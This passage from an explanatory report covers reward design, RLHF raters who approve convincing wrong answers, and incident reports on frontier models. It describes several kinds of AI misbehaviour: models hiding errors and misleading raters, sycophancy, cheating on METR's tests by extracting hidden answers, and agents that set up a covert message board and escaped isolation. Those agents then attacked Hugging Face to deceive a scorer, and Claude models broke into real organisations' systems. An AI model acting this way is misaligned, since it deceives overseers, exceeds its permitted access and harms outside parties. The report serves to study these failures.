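Their example uses the driving returns above and adds a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash. Its expected return is $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, which a person would probably prefer. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is $(5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$.

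The calculation doesn't require a known true reward, unlike Gleave's distance between reward functions. But it can only reveal disagreements about the runs in the set. If every run shows an agent that goes to eat, the coefficient won't reveal that a reward function gives a higher return for staying at the water. Muslimani and colleagues therefore recommend qualitatively different runs, and they generated theirs with agents partly trained on different rewards. For Hungry Thirsty, scores based on 12 runs were highly correlated with scores based on 1,200.

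A high score can also mislead, because every pair counts equally. A reward that orders 99 pairs out of 100 correctly has a coefficient of 0.98, but the one wrong pair might place a disastrous run at the top, and training pushes the agent toward the behavior that the reward ranks highest.

### Whether the score helps designers

In a first study, 11 practitioners repeatedly chose between two rewards for Hungry Thirsty. Given only the rewards, they picked the one that produced better agents 65% of the time, though three of the 11 made no mistakes. This rose to 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and to 95% when a plot of the two rankings was added. The "expert" ranking of runs came from the task's own measure of success, so participants could do well by picking the reward with the higher coefficient. The study therefore shows that the coefficient works on this task, but not that it helped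 people understand the rewards.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. Another 11 practitioners had to choose eight weights for the reward in Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. They watched 15 pairs of clips. One of the researchers, acting as the expert, had marked the better run in each pair. All participants could see each run's return under their current weights, so they could count how often the reward agreed with the expert. Six also saw the coefficient.

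Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of runs for the group with the coefficient and 20% for the group without it. The difference was statistically significant in a one-sided test for improvement ($p = 0.042$), but a two-sided test would roughly double the p-value, putting it above the usual 5% threshold. The 20% average came from five people and had a standard error of 20 percentage points. One nearly perfect reward and four nearly useless ones would produce those figures, and in that case a second nearly perfect reward would have doubled the average.

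The group with the coefficient also reported a lower workload, but still changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 in the other group. With the game's standard reward, which has the same eight components, the agent landed on the pad every time. So even with the coefficient, the average participant was well short of what the right weights could achieve.

Muslimani and colleagues then had a computer adjust the weights to fit 148 of the expert's comparisons. The resulting rewards led to landings in 70% of runs, about as many as the rewards from people who had the coefficient and significantly more than the rewards from people who didn't. In this game, at least, a person could contribute as much by comparing pairs of runs as by adjusting the weights directly.

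### Letting a language model run the loop

Language models can now write and revise rewards too. Most of the methods compared in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) ran this loop for five rounds. In each round, Claude Opus 5 wrote eight rewards, a program trained an agent on each, and the model received feedback on the results before writing the next eight.

If feedback helps, several rounds should do better than one round with the same total number of rewards. The benchmark tested this for one method with 16 rewards on ten table-top tasks for a robot arm. On seven tasks, the way the 16 were divided into rounds made no clear difference. On the other three, writing all 16 at once without feedback gave the worst results. Feedback on trained agents therefore helps a designer of this kind, mainly on tasks that the first attempts don't solve.

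However, the feedback did not bring the rewards closer to each task's reference reward, which the model is never shown. The benchmark measured this for four methods on the ten table-top tasks, using a distance that ignores differences with no effect on the best policy. Between the first round and the last, the distance fell significantly in only 1 of the 40 combinations of method and task and rose in 10. Different rewards can lead to good behaviour, and closeness to the reference reward hardly predicted how well an agent scored, so this isn't necessarily a fault. But it means a designer can't take improving behaviour as a sign that the reward is becoming a more accurate statement of the task.

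Someone still has to judge whether the behaviour is right. Two authors rated 257 clips of the trained robots without knowing which method had produced each one. Their ratings matched the benchmark's score well for table-top tasks but only weakly for care tasks and humanoids. A set of simpler simulated bodies fell in between, with a correlation of 0.57. The correlation for care tasks is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.76.

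The two low correlations have different causes. On the care tasks, the raters were too generous, giving an average score of 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the benchmark's average was 0.24. The arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, but the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool touched the right place. A designer who relied on these clips would keep rewards that don't work.

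On the humanoid tasks, the raters' scores were much lower than the benchmark's, averaging 0.10 against 0.33. The benchmark rewards being upright and moving forward, but the raters didn't regard the resulting flailing as walking or crawling. The raters were arguably right. Nine of the 67 humanoid clips earned more than three-quarters of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. A designer who looked only at the score would have accepted these agents.

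Replacing the human raters with a model doesn't remove the difficulty. When Claude Opus 5 rated the same clips, it did about as well as the people on poor and middling performances. On the best ones, its ratings were off by about 0.42 on average, compared with 0.23 for the people. A method that relies on such ratings therefore gets less accurate feedback once its agents become good. Human inspection also revealed that some camera angles hid the part of the scene that mattered, and that some task descriptions were inaccurate. The researchers re-rendered the obscured clips. Neither fault was in a reward function, so revising the rewards would not have fixed it.

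### Faults that survive the loop

A common fault in hand-written rewards is that an agent can collect points for progress repeatedly by moving in circles. Knox and colleagues saw no such blatant failures in the driving papers, and they suggest that trial and error explains this. A designer who sees a car circling will change the reward before publishing it.

Designers are more likely to miss subtler faults. In one of the papers, a racing car never found the fastest line because it was rewarded for staying in the centre of the track. It still drove well, so a viewer could easily have blamed the lost time on imperfect training. A designer who sees the agent that stays at the water after only a short training run faces the same ambiguity, since the agent may just not have found the food yet.

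Knox and colleagues describe a way to tell whether the reward or the learning is at fault. The designer takes the run that looks wrong, changes it just enough to remove the flaw, and calculates the return of both versions. If the flawed run has the higher return, the reward is probably at fault and it makes sense to revise it. If the corrected run has the higher return, the agent has not yet learned the better-rewarded behaviour, and changing the reward may only adapt it to a weak learner. In the racing example, the designer would compare the actual lap with one that cuts the corners.

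The loop also limits what a designer can conclude from a clean viewing. Suppose a designer could come up with 100 rewards, of which 40 are sound, 40 have a fault that shows in the clips they watch, and 20 have a fault that doesn't. Watching the clips rules out the 40 with visible faults, so the share of faulty rewards falls from 60% to a third. The remaining faults don't show in clips of this sort, so watching more such clips won't reduce the share further.

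To catch the rest, the designer needs a check that played no part in the revisions, such as a layout that nobody used for tuning, a second learning algorithm, a force sensor on the patient's arm, or a set of ranked runs put aside at the start. Once the designer has revised the reward to pass that check, the check is no longer independent, and they need a new one.

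## Human raters who approve wrong answers

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using human judgments instead of a written reward function. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the one that looked more like grasping. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the raters judge depth.

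These raters did the same job as an inspector who watches clips of a finished agent, except that their verdicts were used in training. When the raters were fooled, training produced more of whatever had fooled them, whereas an inspector's mistake lets one bad agent through.

### How ratings become a reward

The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it for Atari games and simulated robots. It repeats a cycle:

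1. The agent acts, at first at random, and a program cuts clips from its runs.
2. A person sees two clips and picks the better one.
3. The program trains a reward model to predict such choices.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the agent's policy to raise the reward that the model predicts.
5. The program picks new pairs of clips, preferring those where the reward model is least certain, and returns to step 2.

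Step 3 needs an assumption about how choices relate to rewards. The usual one is that a person prefers clip $A$ to clip $B$ with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G(A) - G(B))}}$$

where $G$ is the clip's return. If people choose $A$ 88% of the time, the reward model learns that $A$ is worth about 2 points more than $B$.

The method is useful because people can often recognise behaviour they would struggle to define. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick, and their robot's backflip was less elegant. For language models, people compare written answers instead of clips.

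The drawback is that the raters' inspection becomes the specification. Suppose half of a language model's answers are right, and raters approve 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 60%. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that raters approve 65% of them, overall approval rises to 72.5% even though the model is no more accurate. To achieve the same rise through accuracy alone, the model would have to get 81% of its answers right. On hard questions, learning to make convincing mistakes may be much easier than learning to answer correctly. Raters may also be inclined to approve from the start, as people were in one of the experiments on formal specifications.

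### Raters who see only part of the scene

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what happens when raters can't see everything the agent does. In their model, a rater sees some observations, forms a belief about what happened, and judges the run by the return they expect given that belief. Call this apparent return $G_{\text{obs}}$ and the true return $G$. The rater's errors on a run are

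$$E^+ = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}} - G), \qquad E^- = \max(0,\; G - G_{\text{obs}})$$

so $E^+$ measures overestimation and $E^-$ underestimation. Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors over a policy's runs to define two failures, each relative to a reference policy such as the truly best one:

- A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if raters overestimate it more than the reference policy and its apparent return is higher.
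- A policy shows *overjustification* if raters underestimate it less than the reference policy and its true return is lower.

Their examples involve an assistant that installs software while the rater reads only a log. The following numbers are invented. An installation works half the time. Success is worth 6 points, a failure with an error message −4, and a failure with the message hidden −5, because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. Not trying is worth 0. The log is empty both after a hidden failure and when the assistant never tried. A trusting rater thinks there is only a 20% chance that an empty log means a hidden failure, and so values an empty log at 0.2 × (−5) = −1.

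| What the assistant does | True average return | Apparent average return |
|---|---|---|
| Tries, and lets errors appear in the log | 1 | 1 |
| Tries, and hides errors | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Does not try | 0 | −1 |

Training on this rater's choices gives the agent an incentive to hide errors, which is called deceptive inflation. If the rater thought the chance of a concealed failure was above 80%, an empty log would look worse than an error message and the incentive would disappear.

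But a suspicious rater can also leave the user worse off. Suppose another program always installs correctly and prints nothing. The assistant can ask for a long log, but the user dislikes long logs, so the installation is then worth 4 points instead of 6. If a rater thinks silence means success only half the time, they value the silent installation at 3 points, and training favours the long log. In this case of overjustification, the rater's underestimate falls from 3 points to 0, but the user loses 2 points. A more trusting rater doesn't solve this either. If they value silence at 5.4 points, an assistant that silently installs nothing also gets 5.4.

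Lang and colleagues prove that ratings of this kind can't go wrong in any other way, provided each state always produces the same observation. Write $J$ for a policy's average true return and $J_{\text{obs}}$ for its average apparent return. By the definitions above,

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + \overline{E}^+ - \overline{E}^-$$

Suppose the policy that looks best to raters has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ but a lower $J$ than the truly best policy. Then its $\overline{E}^+$ is higher or its $\overline{E}^-$ is lower. The first case is deceptive inflation and the second is overjustification.

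Designers who know what raters believe when shown an empty log can correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated rater in four small cases. Ordinary training found the best policy in none of them, and the corrected method found it in three, though one of those was luck. In practice nobody knows raters' beliefs this precisely. The white lines around the robot hand were a simpler remedy, because they changed what raters could see.

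### Convincing wrong answers

People who rate language models often have all the relevant material in front of them but too little time to read it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used human raters to test whether RLHF makes mistakes harder to catch under these conditions.

In the first task, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, could read the passage, typically several thousand words long, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, a model wrote a program to solve a competition problem. Ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to judge whether the program was correct, and they could write tests and run it. Raters in both tasks earned more for correct judgements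 and didn't know whether an output came from a model before or after RLHF. Each version of each model answered 250 questions.

Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model in two ways, once with a task-specific reward model that imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and once with a general one that learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers to their own questions. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest of the problem's tests. A pilot study had shown that their raters relied on a few simple tests of their own. The substitute's correlation with the raters (0.59) was almost as high as the raters' correlation with each other (0.63).

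| Training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward model, raters ended up doing worse than chance. The last column counts only questions that both versions got wrong, so it doesn't reflect a change in which questions the model failed.

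Raters also grew more confident in their mistakes. On the reading questions, more of them were 100% sure that a wrong answer was right. On the programs, the increase was mainly at 75%, perhaps because everyone knew the problems were hard. (The payment scheme discouraged raters from answering "unsure", so Wen and colleagues warn against treating these figures as true probabilities.)

After RLHF, the error rate rose for 71% and 76% of the raters in the two question-answering conditions and for 90% of those who judged programs, so a few gullible people can't explain the result. The raters weren't making less effort either. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it.

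RLHF changed the wrong answers. Before RLHF, a model's argument sometimes started in favor of one answer and ended in favor of the other. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent, and its made-up quotations and statistics were more relevant. Wrong programs had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, which pushed raters towards testing the code instead of reading it. One such program passed all four of a rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The program from before RLHF failed the rater's first test.

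Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, as the auditors in the sandbagging game did. It recognised flawed programs almost perfectly when they came from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on the programs in this study.

### What caused the errors

In a control condition, Wen and colleagues trained the models on the correct labels, rewarding an answer only if it was right and a program only if it passed every test. Raters then judged 160 of the original 250 questions. The models' accuracy improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and the rate at which raters accepted wrong outputs increased far less than before. On the reading questions, the arguments were generally unconvincing and raters often chose "unsure". On the programs, raters became more confident, but their confidence also matched their accuracy more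 closely.

The control shows that the mistakes became convincing because of the flawed reward, not because of reinforcement learning itself. But it doesn't show what the flaw was, because the correct labels differ from the reward models in more than one way. The labels are free of human weaknesses, but they also contain information about the passage that the reward models may have lacked.

In ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report that neither reward model saw the passage when scoring an answer, and that the model in training saw only the beginning of it. Using GPT-4o as a judge, they estimate that 86–88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to determine the right answer. When they reran the original code, the trained models ended up choosing "A" almost every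 time or "B" almost every time. A reward model that can't check answers can only score how plausible they sound, so a model that can't find the right answer can improve its score only by sounding plausible.

They then repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full passage. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training hadn't improved it. When they removed the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the predicted reward rose. So the missing text explains why the model didn't learn to answer correctly, but the original drop in accuracy as reward rose also depended on the older model or the prompts.

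This is a serious problem for the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models. It matters less for the finding that human raters approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers even though they had the passage. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so their experiment doesn't show how often raters would accept the corrected model's remaining mistakes. They also did not test the task-specific reward model.

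The programming result is better supported. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. But in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The reward was also obviously flawed, since it checked programs about as superficially as the raters did, and training produced programs that survived superficial checks.

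Wen and colleagues reply in the same post that they withheld the passage to imitate people with no time to consult a long text, and that popular training software commonly truncates inputs. People do face such time pressure, but a simulation of it should still let them glance at the passage. The original paper also didn't mention that the text was missing, so its readers couldn't judge how realistic the simulation was.

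Both sides accept that rewarding approval can encourage misleading behaviour. Chandna and colleagues note that this has happened in deployed systems, though those systems learned from users' reactions rather than from paid raters. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is probably the best-known case. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) gives further experimental evidence. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, 48% more than before. On a set of marketplace conversations, the model also made more unverified claims, used more empty rhetoric and vague qualifiers, and more often misled with literally true statements. These measures describe the model's language, so they don't show how many readers would have believed it.

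### Help from a model that criticises

If raters overlook mistakes, another model could point them out. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 to critique code. The human reviewers came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review.

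Training a critic on human ratings could repeat the original problem, since a rater may approve a confident complaint about a bug that doesn't exist. McAleese and colleagues therefore had contractors insert a subtle bug into a program, describe it, and then rank several critiques of that program. The contractors already knew about the bug, so they could tell whether a critique had found it.

The critics caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers. For naturally occurring mistakes, contractors preferred the critics' reviews to human ones 63% of the time. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as "flawless". This is direct evidence that raters of a commercial system approve wrong answers, but we can't calculate how often without knowing the total number of answers searched.

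Critics also invent bugs. Reviewers who started from a critic's comments and could edit or delete them caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. Their reviews were also more comprehensive than those of people working alone. McAleese and colleagues judged the reviews by ratings of qualities such as comprehensiveness, but did not measure whether reviewers who had a critic's help approved fewer faulty programs.

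Simpler help has been less effective. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult questions and let them talk to a version of GPT-4 that was right on 75% of them. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always correct. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which improved their accuracy when the model was wrong but not overall. When a model is right 75% of the time, losing 4 percentage points of accuracy on the questions it gets right cancels a gain of 12 points on the rest.

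In a second study, participants checked GPT-4's long answers by searching online, and one group also received the model's advice on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people with a model's help had outperformed both the model and people alone. They found that people had probably contributed to that success by filling gaps in the model's knowledge, an advantage that shrinks as models learn more.

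### Debate between models

In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. Researchers hope that each side will expose the other's mistakes. They often compare debate with "consultancy", where a single model argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate and consultancy on claims about COVID-19. Among people with mainstream views, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after they read debates, but fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after consultancy.

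Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose ten scientific and technical developments that few people know about. They arranged for about half the participants to start with a false general belief. Participants picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. With consultancy instead of debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change.

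Accuracy rose substantially with debate but was still low for a choice between two options. The percentages are consistent with 38 and 53 correct answers from 92 people. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy after debate is therefore about 47% to 68%, so the judges may have done no better than chance. In another experiment, a weighted vote among several judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

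Replacing human judges with weaker language models gave mixed results. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but that drop could be due to chance.

According to Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work, debate has helped when the debaters can read a text that the judge can't see. Without that difference in information, holding a debate hasn't consistently worked better than having the judge answer without one.

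The debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiment had no training in debate, which may make the method look better than it is. If developers train debaters to win, the judge's verdict becomes a reward, and debaters get as much reward for exploiting the judge's weaknesses as for making sound arguments. Carro and colleagues cite one experiment in which training with a weaker model as judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems, although the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another, debate training led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on a model's feedback.

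### Raters, time and models

Wen and colleagues screened their raters, who were not specialists in the subjects of the passages. They hired 45 people for the reading task and kept 35 after a trial, removing those with very low accuracy, especially those who blindly agreed with the model. For the programming task, they kept 10 of 20. An unscreened group might well have approved more wrong answers. The experiment did not include more skilled raters.

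Raters would surely catch more errors in a passage of several thousand words if they had an afternoon instead of three minutes. But people who vote on chatbot answers often spend less than three minutes, and the contractors in McAleese and colleagues' study took around 50 minutes and still missed many bugs that a model found. Extra time helps less when the reviewer doesn't know the relevant software library.

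The models were small even for 2024, with about seven billion parameters each. A stronger model can often raise its reward by being right, as the corrected training run suggests, so it may rely less on persuasive mistakes. But its remaining mistakes will tend to be in areas where it outperforms the raters. No one has measured the size of either effect yet. The human studies of critiques and debate don't settle the matter, because none tested raters on answers from a model that RLHF had already made more convincing.

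## Incident and release reports from frontier AI systems

Experimenters who know the right answers can measure how often raters approve wrong ones. A company that trains a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) has to decide without that knowledge whether to release it or keep a test running. Since 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside investigators have published several accounts detailed enough to compare what people saw with what the model was doing.

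### A ChatGPT update that users liked in testing

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI reduced the problem on 27 April by changing the model's system prompt, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

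OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good before the update's release, and that the small number of users who received the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the experienced testers who talked to the model were concerned about its tone and style, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly name sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for a while and its published guidelines discourage the behaviour. The company weighed the testers' unease against the users' approval and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

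OpenAI attributes the sycophancy to a combination of training changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 1 point and a flattering one 0.7, while user ratings give them 0.6 and 0.8. If one change makes user ratings 35% of the total reward, the honest answer earns 0.86 and the flattering one about 0.74. If a second change raises that share to 70%, the honest answer earns 0.72 and the flattering one 0.77, so training now favours flattery. Either change alone leaves the honest answer ahead, so testing them separately would not have revealed the problem.

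The fault therefore began in the specification, and the model learned what the reward favoured. The A/B test was poorly suited to catching it because, like the reward, it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to please users would do well on it. The testers who talked to the model were a more independent check.

Public use exposed the GPT-4o update's sycophancy within days. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) describes how users reacted before OpenAI withdrew the update. OpenAI first explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, in a statement that a user of its forum copied into *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). Three days later, OpenAI published the account that included the testers' doubts.

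It is unclear whether OpenAI should have held back this GPT-4o update because its testers felt uneasy about it. The company had made five major updates to the model in about a year, and it doesn't report how often testers felt uneasy about the others. If they had similar doubts about every update, their doubts about this one carried little information. OpenAI has since said that it will block releases because of such impressions even when the A/B results look good, and has added tests for sycophancy.

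### A score that depended on how METR counted cheating

In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. Task length is the time a person would need, as eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, so a model with a ten-hour horizon might finish a ten-hour task in minutes.

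The model often cheated. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated.

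| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. If the evaluators count cheating as failure, its success rate is 30% and its horizon is below 16 hours. If they count cheating as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is above 16 hours. If they drop those four runs, the rate is 50% and the horizon is exactly 16 hours.

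Counting cheating as failure gives the model no credit for tasks it could have solved honestly but didn't. Counting it as success measures how good the model is at getting a passing mark. Leaving the runs out would be reasonable if the model cheated at random. But a model may well cheat most on tasks it can't solve, and then the remaining runs make it look better than it is. Here, leaving them out also removed all the data on several especially informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

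METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It used the general trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, to conclude that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its rivals. This seems reasonable, but METR's own test then contributed little to the conclusion. The figures also depend on how much cheating METR detected, because an undetected cheat counts as an honest success in all three rows.

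METR's inspection caught the cheating before anyone relied on the score. The fault lay in the model's learned behaviour, but the tests contributed by passing answers obtained in forbidden ways. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so some of the difference between models may come from the test.

OpenAI had told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found this partly reassuring, reasoning that if OpenAI could catch these incidents, it would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies. METR would worry more if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

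A drop in reports of misbehaviour is hard to interpret, because reviewers can report only what they notice. If the share of runs they report falls from 10% to 1%, the model may be misbehaving a tenth as often, or reviewers may be missing nine in ten of the cases they would once have caught. Reading more runs in the same way wouldn't show which explanation is right. METR thinks an ordinary test before release can't settle this, and that evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems.

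### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another.

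Signs of trouble had appeared in training two months earlier, as OpenAI reported in its technical account of August 2026. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a request for it on a server that agents used to fetch software packages. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and the server became an improvised message board. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using the board and some internet access that the company had not allowed. OpenAI staff received more signs over the following weeks.

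| Date | What OpenAI staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert about unusual network activity, which they traced to ExploitGym agents using the server as a message board | Advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | The server had failed, and they found evidence that someone had taken administrator control of it | Took the server offline, replaced it, blocked the known weaknesses and let testing resume on 7 July |
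| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Stopped the test and found evidence of a link to Hugging Face the next day |

The staff who investigated on 27 June correctly described what the agents were doing but misjudged how much it mattered. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were unaware in early July of the board's existence or its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) states more bluntly that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

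In July, OpenAI treated the problem as a weakness in the server. It blocked the weaknesses it had found and reported one to the server's developer, but then ran agents with the same learned behaviour on the same test. By 8 July, the day after testing resumed, agents had found new ways to exchange messages and reach the internet.

OpenAI's monitoring played no part in ending the attack. Many of the agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July, for reasons the outside investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI, which did not yet know that its agents were responsible, contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data.

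### What the agents were trying to do

In late August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with the research group Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) notes that people had earlier believed one or two agents were responsible.

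Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve as intended. An ExploitGym task requires an agent to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. METR cites an estimate by the test's creators that in 30–40% of the tasks, the flaw doesn't lead to the string. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of its 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

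The agents soon worked out the secret strings by another method, but they had instructions to use only the intended flaw. They expected an automated scorer to read the record of their run and reject a string obtained any other way, so hundreds of them worked on ways to deceive it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for information about the scorer, whereas OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions. METR bases its conclusion on an AI system's classification of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The system tagged 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' runs, and agents could have both tags. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 of them, and solutions or other agents' runs for about 30. METR did not have time to check these labels closely, so the evidence that both motives were present is stronger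 than the evidence that the scorer was the more common main motive.

According to METR, OpenAI wasn't running the check that the agents were trying to defeat. The agents could have passed by submitting the strings they already had. So OpenAI enforced a looser specification than the one in the instructions, and much of the agents' effort went into meeting a requirement that existed only in their reading of the test. Nobody who looked only at the scoring program would have predicted this attack.

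OpenAI then searched the models' training records and found that training had rewarded cheating. For example, one agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it, and earned a positive reward. Cheating and out-of-bounds probing became more common over the course of training. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have, rose sharply.

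Specification, learned behaviour and checking all failed here. OpenAI rewarded forbidden shortcuts in training without noticing, and set tasks that had no proper solution. The models learned to persist by any available route and did so outside the test. People then saw the behaviour and let it continue. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks, so it doesn't treat the episode as only a computer security failure.

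### Three break-ins that nobody had noticed

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to start looking through its own tests on 23 July. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes them.

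In each test, the model had to find a secret string hidden on another machine in a simulated network. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. The models did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment.

In the first incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public registry. It was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

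The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything, and neither had Anthropic or Irregular. The records existed, but for up to three months no one read them closely enough. Anthropic says that checking the internet connection before the tests or monitoring the logs during them could have exposed the problem sooner.

A casual look at the records would probably have missed these incidents. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and found six that belonged to them, or about one in 23,500. A reviewer who picked 300 runs at random would have had a 1.3% chance of including any of the six.

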